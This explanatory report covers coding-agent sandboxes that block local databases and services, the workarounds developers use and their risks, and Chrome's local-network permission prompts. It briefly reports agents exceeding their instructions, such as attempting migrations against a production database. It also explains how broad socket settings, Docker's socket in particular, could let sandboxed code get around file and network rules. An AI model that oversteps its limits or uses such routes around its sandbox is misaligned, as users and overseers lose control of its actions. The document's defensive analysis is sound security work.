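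## What the block breaks, and how developers respond

An effective block also stops requests the developer wants. Agents spend much of their time running tests, and tests often need a database, a container or a web server on the same laptop. First-hand reports from 2026 show which tasks fail, but they come from people who had problems, so they don't show how common the failures are.

### Tests, containers and internal names

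Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, can run the agent's commands in a sandbox. In spring 2026, a Mac user reported in *Cursor agent is unable to run terminal commands that connect to Docker* that the agent could not run the tests for a Rails web application. The application's MySQL database ran in a Docker container on the same Mac. The agent always reported "no local MySQL", but the same command worked whenever the user pasted it into an ordinary terminal.

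Access to company package registries can fail too. In *MacOS sandbox blocking Docker socket connection*, bdoyle0182 reports that a company had put its own Docker registry on Cursor's allowlist, but the agent still could not download from it. The Docker command must first contact Docker's background program through a Unix socket, and the sandbox refused that connection. Cursor's staff reproduced the fault and suggested temporarily allowing all network access, which they called "broader than ideal". As the administrator for a whole company, bdoyle0182 could not accept that.

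Browser tests need a web server, which often runs on the host. Mossaka (2026) described a failure in AWF, a tool that runs agents in containers behind a firewall. Users could add `localhost` to the allowed domains, but the exception did not work, so Playwright browser tests could not reach the developer's server. The firewall rejected traffic to the host's gateway address, and `localhost` still referred to the container. The fix of 25 March opened individual ports on the gateway and pointed `localhost` at the host. As a result, a test that starts its own server inside the container may now try to connect to the host instead.

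Some Codex users on macOS could not use private DNS reliably, even after turning on the broad `allow_local_binding` setting. According to the notes on OpenAI's April 2026 DNS fix, blocked DNS queries were one cause. The other was Codex's `NO_PROXY` list, which contained hostname suffixes that could make programs look up internal names themselves instead of passing them to the proxy. OpenAI removed the suffixes.

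### Deliberate refusals, bugs and misleading errors

Codex blocks 10.0.0.5 by design when no rule lists it, whereas a bug in AWF made it ignore an exception that the user had written. A developer sees a failed command in both cases, but a wider setting is a reasonable response only to the first, and only if no narrower rule will work.

In April 2026, Cursor user hashr47 reported in *Agent-shell sandbox DNS resolution broken* that curl and other tools on a remote Ubuntu machine could not resolve any hostname, even with full network permission. Ubuntu's DNS configuration file was a link to a file in a folder that the sandbox did not expose. Cursor's staff confirmed the fault and suggested running commands without the sandbox. One user in the discussion refused to do this and set up a custom HTTP proxy that did the lookups instead.

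Users' diagnoses can be unreliable. In the same discussion, hashr47 reported that an update had fixed the bug, then realised that the successful commands had run on a Mac, which never had the problem.

In *CoreDNS unreachable inside sandbox*, Mansoor-Haghighi described an agent that could not reach its DNS server at the private address 10.43.0.10. When the agent requested `google.com` with curl, the sandbox's proxy returned status code 403. This shows that curl reached the proxy without a working DNS lookup, although the user blamed DNS for the failure. The proxy had probably refused the destination. If so, fixing DNS would not have made the request succeed.

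The *Sandbox troubleshooting* guide from Apache Magpie, an open-source framework for coding agents, lists many such errors with their causes. The table combines some of them with cases from other products.

| What the developer sees | Easy conclusion | Actual cause | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Address already in use" from a test server | Another program has the port | The sandbox may be blocking the test's connection to its own server | Apache Magpie |
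| "Connection refused" at 127.0.0.1 | The laptop's service has crashed | The service is outside the virtual machine | Docker |
| "Could not resolve host" | The network is down | The sandbox hides a DNS file | hashr47 |
| An empty list of virtual machines from Podman, an alternative to Docker | No machine exists | The sandbox hides the folder that describes them | Apache Magpie |
| An SSH key on a hardware token fails | The token is faulty | The sandbox blocks the socket of the program that handles the key | Apache Magpie |

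Apache Magpie also supplies a script that looks for these messages after every command and prints a hint beside the error. For Codex on a Mac, OpenAI offers a test command, `codex sandbox macos`, with a `--log-denials` option. Checking the log first is better than widening a rule to see whether the error goes away.

Some published fixes allow more access than their documentation suggests. Apache Magpie's guide recommends allowing `localhost` and 127.0.0.1 when a test cannot query its own server. This also opens the laptop's other services to the agent, though the guide argues that it adds no exposure because the traffic stays on the machine. On a Mac, `allowLocalBinding` opens every local port, though the guide says it adds no outbound destinations.

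In the MySQL case, the sandbox may not have been the only problem, because the tests also failed when the user turned it off. Cursor's staff blamed Docker's Unix socket, although an application normally reaches a database in a container through a network port. They recommended allowing all network access, which increases exposure, but a user in the related discussion who did this still could not connect to a Docker database.

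### The makandra case

The software company makandra published its sandbox guide on 23 June 2026. Its developers wanted Claude Code to run Rails tests against PostgreSQL, but commands in the sandbox could not reach a database listening on the laptop's `localhost`. The guide solves this in two steps:

1. Rails reads the database's location from a file called `database.yml`. The guide changes the file so that it omits `host: localhost` when the variable `SANDBOX_RUNTIME` is set. Inside the sandbox, Rails then connects through PostgreSQL's Unix socket.
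2. The developer sets `allowAllUnixSockets` to `true` so that the sandbox permits the connection.

The company warns that the second step gives sandboxed commands access to every socket on the system. It judges the risk "acceptable" because without that step Claude Code could not run tests in the sandbox, and would either do its job badly or run outside the sandbox more often.

The same guide strongly recommends strict mode, which stops Claude Code from retrying a failed command outside the sandbox. The team therefore loosened another control partly to keep this one. makandra's notice of 9 September, *Updated*, records a new rule against editing Claude Code's main settings file, but the advice on sockets did not change.

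The tests need only one socket, but the setting opens all of them. If the developer's account can use Docker, sandboxed commands can use Docker's socket to get around the sandbox's file and network rules. The setting can also expose the program that holds the developer's SSH keys. PostgreSQL often identifies callers on its socket by their operating-system account, so a sandboxed command may get all of the developer's database rights, including access to the development data.

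makandra describes the sandbox as "guardrails, not a jail". By that standard the decision is defensible, because an agent that makes an honest mistake is unlikely to look for Docker's socket, although a hostile package might well do so.

On a Mac, Claude Code can allow a single Unix socket by its path. On Linux, according to Apache Magpie, the sandbox's filter stops programs from creating any Unix socket, regardless of path. The only setting that lifts the filter allows access to every socket visible inside the sandbox, so Apache Magpie combines it with `denyRead` rules that hide sensitive sockets. makandra's instructions for database access omit these rules but link to separate advice on restricting the sandbox.

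Developers could also allow only port 5432 on `localhost` in Claude Code's proxy and run a small relay inside the sandbox. Rails would connect to the relay, which would ask the proxy for a tunnel to the database. This takes more work, and the relay must log in to the proxy if required.

The case gives some support to the claim that strict defaults push users towards settings broader than they need. The default blocked an ordinary task, and the quickest official remedy was far too broad. But the lack of an option to allow a single socket on Linux contributed as much as the default did. A weaker default would not clearly have been safer. If the sandbox had shared the laptop's loopback, the tests would have run without the socket setting, but every user's local ports would have been open to the sandbox, including those of people who never run a database.

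The team's sandbox still limits which files commands can change and which websites they can contact directly. The team would otherwise have run the tests outside the sandbox, which would have removed both limits for those commands.

### Evidence beyond individual reports

Nobody seems to have measured how often a local block leads developers to choose wider settings. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) has the closest figures, which cover permission prompts of every kind. Users start 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions in the mode that skips permission prompts. About 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that approves certain shell commands in advance.

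These figures show that many developers choose convenience when a safeguard keeps interrupting them, but not why. Someone who skips prompts inside a disposable virtual machine may be acting sensibly, and the 62% includes anyone who clicked "don't ask again" once for a harmless command. Anthropic published the figures to support replacing manual approval with an automated check, so it had a reason to stress the weaknesses of manual approval.

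Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires network or host access breaks the isolation. The reports from Cursor's users and makandra fit that description. Together with the figures on skipped prompts, they make it plausible that strict local blocks cause some users to allow too much access, but they aren't enough to estimate how many.

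### Remedies compared

The remedies differ in what a hostile package in the same sandbox could reach.

| Remedy | What becomes reachable | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Run the database or server inside the sandbox | Only that copy | Some setup, little in a virtual machine |
| Use a disposable database with its own credentials | Test data, plus whatever the network rule opens | Create an account and load test data |
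| Forward one port | One service | A relay program or a product that supports it |
| Add one exception | One port in Docker, every port on `localhost` in Codex | One line |
| Approve one command outside the sandbox | Everything the user can reach, while the command runs | One click each time |
| Turn the block off | All local and private destinations that other rules allow | One line, which often stays in place |

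Running the dependency inside the sandbox is the best first choice for tests. In Docker's virtual machines, the agent has administrator rights and can install and start a database itself. Any containers it creates stay separate from the laptop's own and disappear with the sandbox. The main drawback is the setup, which a team can save in a template. This does not help if the tests need a large shared dataset or a service that only runs on company hardware.

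Developers can still view a website the agent is building. Docker's command `sbx ports my-sandbox --publish 8080:3000` makes port 3000 in the sandbox available at port 8080 on the laptop. This is safer than forwarding a port the other way, because the laptop connects to the sandbox and the agent gains no access to the laptop. The server has to listen on all of the sandbox's interfaces, which many development servers do only with an extra option such as `--host 0.0.0.0`. Docker publishes the port only on the laptop's loopback interface, so other computers on the Wi-Fi network can't open the site.

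Docker's rule allowing access to a single port is the easiest narrow fix for a service that must stay on the laptop, such as a language model on port 11434, but Codex has no equivalent.

A disposable database limits the damage an agent can do once a connection is open. Anthropic's internal records of agents exceeding their instructions include attempted migrations (changes to a database's structure) against a production database. An account that can log in only to a test database would stop such a migration, provided the sandbox contains no other database passwords. Restricting the database login doesn't limit access to other services that the same network rule opens, so it works best with a rule that opens only the database's port.

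Containers are harder to handle because Docker's socket is so powerful. Apache Magpie puts a gateway outside the sandbox that holds the connection to Docker and checks each request. For example, the gateway refuses to start a container with access to the user's SSH folder. It also refuses the request stream used by BuildKit, Docker's newer system for building images, because it can't inspect that stream. For this and other reasons, the development tool of Apache Airflow, a large workflow project, doesn't work through the gateway. When the gateway blocks the tool, Apache Magpie instructs the agent to stop and report the refusal, and the user can run the tool in an ordinary terminal.

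The exposure from approving a single command depends on the command. Anthropic explains that Claude Code can retry a failed command outside the sandbox if the user agrees. If the command is a test suite, every library in the suite then runs with the user's full rights. According to makandra, commands the user has already approved in the permission settings run outside the sandbox without a prompt. Single approvals suit short commands the user understands, such as a query that lists a database's tables, but work poorly for tests that run many times a day.

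Turning the block off takes the least effort, but it usually stays off after the task is finished. Disabling it makes sense when the whole agent runs on a separate machine with nothing valuable on its network.

### Browsers ask before local access

A sandbox could ask the user for permission when a command first tries to reach a local service, instead of requiring an exception in advance. Web browsers have begun to do this for websites. The danger is similar, since a hostile site can use a visitor's browser to reach devices behind their firewall. MDN gives the example of a site that changes a router's DNS settings and so controls which websites the household reaches.

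Google first tried Private Network Access, in which Chrome sent the local device a preliminary request and connected only if the device's response allowed it. *Intent to Extend Experiment*, a notice from Chrome's developers, reports that Local Network Access replaced this design. With Local Network Access, Chrome asks the user for permission instead, so it does not depend on manufacturers updating old printers and routers.

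Chrome 142 introduced the prompt, according to the University of Illinois' *Google Chrome Local Network Access Permission*. At first, a single permission covered both the user's own machine and other devices on the network. Chao (2026), in *Intent to Ship*, announced that Chrome 145 would split it in two on desktop and Android. The `loopback-network` permission covers programs on the user's own machine, and `local-network` covers other devices, such as a printer. A user can therefore let a site find a printer without also giving it access to a database on the laptop.

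Chrome uses the destination's IP address, rather than its hostname, to decide which permission applies. According to Chrome for Developers (2025), loopback is any destination that resolves to the local machine, and Chrome, like Codex, checks the IPv4 address inside an IPv4-mapped IPv6 address. Sites on a company's internal network also need permission to contact the visitor's own machine.

Chrome keeps the old permission name for compatibility, but querying it can give a misleading result. If the user has allowed one of the new permissions and not yet decided on the other, the query returns "allowed". A site could then treat access to the user's laptop as permitted when the user has allowed access only to the printer.

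Chrome shows the permission prompt only on sites that use a secure connection, normally HTTPS. Requests from other sites fail. Visualware, which sells network-testing software, warns its customers that tests run from those sites fail without explanation. Chrome remembers the user's choice for each site, so a user who clicks "Block" has to find the setting and change it before that site can connect.

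Support is clearest in Chrome. According to Localtonet's *Chrome Local Network Access for APIs and WebSockets* (2026), it covered ordinary web requests from version 142 and WebSockets, which keep a two-way connection open, from version 147. The consultancy Topedia expected the prompt to arrive in Microsoft Edge 142 in late October 2025. Support in Firefox and Safari is less certain, so developers should not rely on the visitor's browser to protect a local service.

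A browser can identify the site requesting access and save the permission decision for that site, but a sandbox's proxy often can't tell which program in the sandbox is requesting a connection. Permission meant for a test suite therefore also applies to a malicious package in the same sandbox.

### Fatigue, unattended runs and vague messages

People approve most permission prompts. Anthropic reported an approval rate of 93% in its earlier article and 97% in August 2026. Most commands are safe, so a high rate is not a fault in itself. Anthropic therefore had a research company run a test with 1,053 paid professional testers. In each session, the research company replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

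The testers worked on a project that was not their own, so they may have been less careful than developers are with their own projects. In real use, people rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests they do read some requests, though a whole plan is easier to judge than a single shell command.

Fewer prompts might help people notice a rare one about a local database. Anthropic measured an 84% reduction in prompts when it introduced its sandbox, which would cut a session's fifty prompts to eight. But even early in a session, about five in six testers approved the dangerous command, so a prompt cannot replace the default block or justify opening more than one service at a time.

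Nobody can answer an approval prompt during an overnight run. Codex's `--ask-for-approval never` option turns off these prompts but keeps the sandbox. Companies can also make Claude Code block unlisted domains without asking. An unattended agent therefore needs its exceptions configured before it starts, and refusing is the only safe response to an unexpected local request.

The wording of a prompt also matters. Chrome's prompt for letting a site "Look for and connect to any device on your local network" does not identify the device. A sandbox prompt that mentions only `localhost` would be just as vague, since it could mean a harmless test server or a debugger that can run code. A port number helps, but port 5432 might be a test database or an SSH tunnel to a production server. The proxy could ask the operating system which program is listening and show its name along with the port and the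 command that made the request, so that a user who saw "ssh" instead of "postgres" would at least have a reason to stop.

Blocked requests also need clear error messages. After Chrome 142 came out, a developer reported in *Chrome 142 default flag breaks network requests* that an extension for the online-shop platform Shopify had stopped working on `localhost`. The browser showed a CORS error, which normally means that a server has not permitted requests from another site. The fix was a permission in the browser, but a developer who saw that error could spend hours changing the server's settings.

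Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which a second model reviews each risky action. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test with 1,053 people. In an earlier evaluation on 52 real cases of agents exceeding their instructions, it missed 17%. The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the output of those commands. A command such as `bin/rails test` is the same whether the settings point to a test database or a production one. A network rule can allow the test database and block the production one if they have different addresses or ports.
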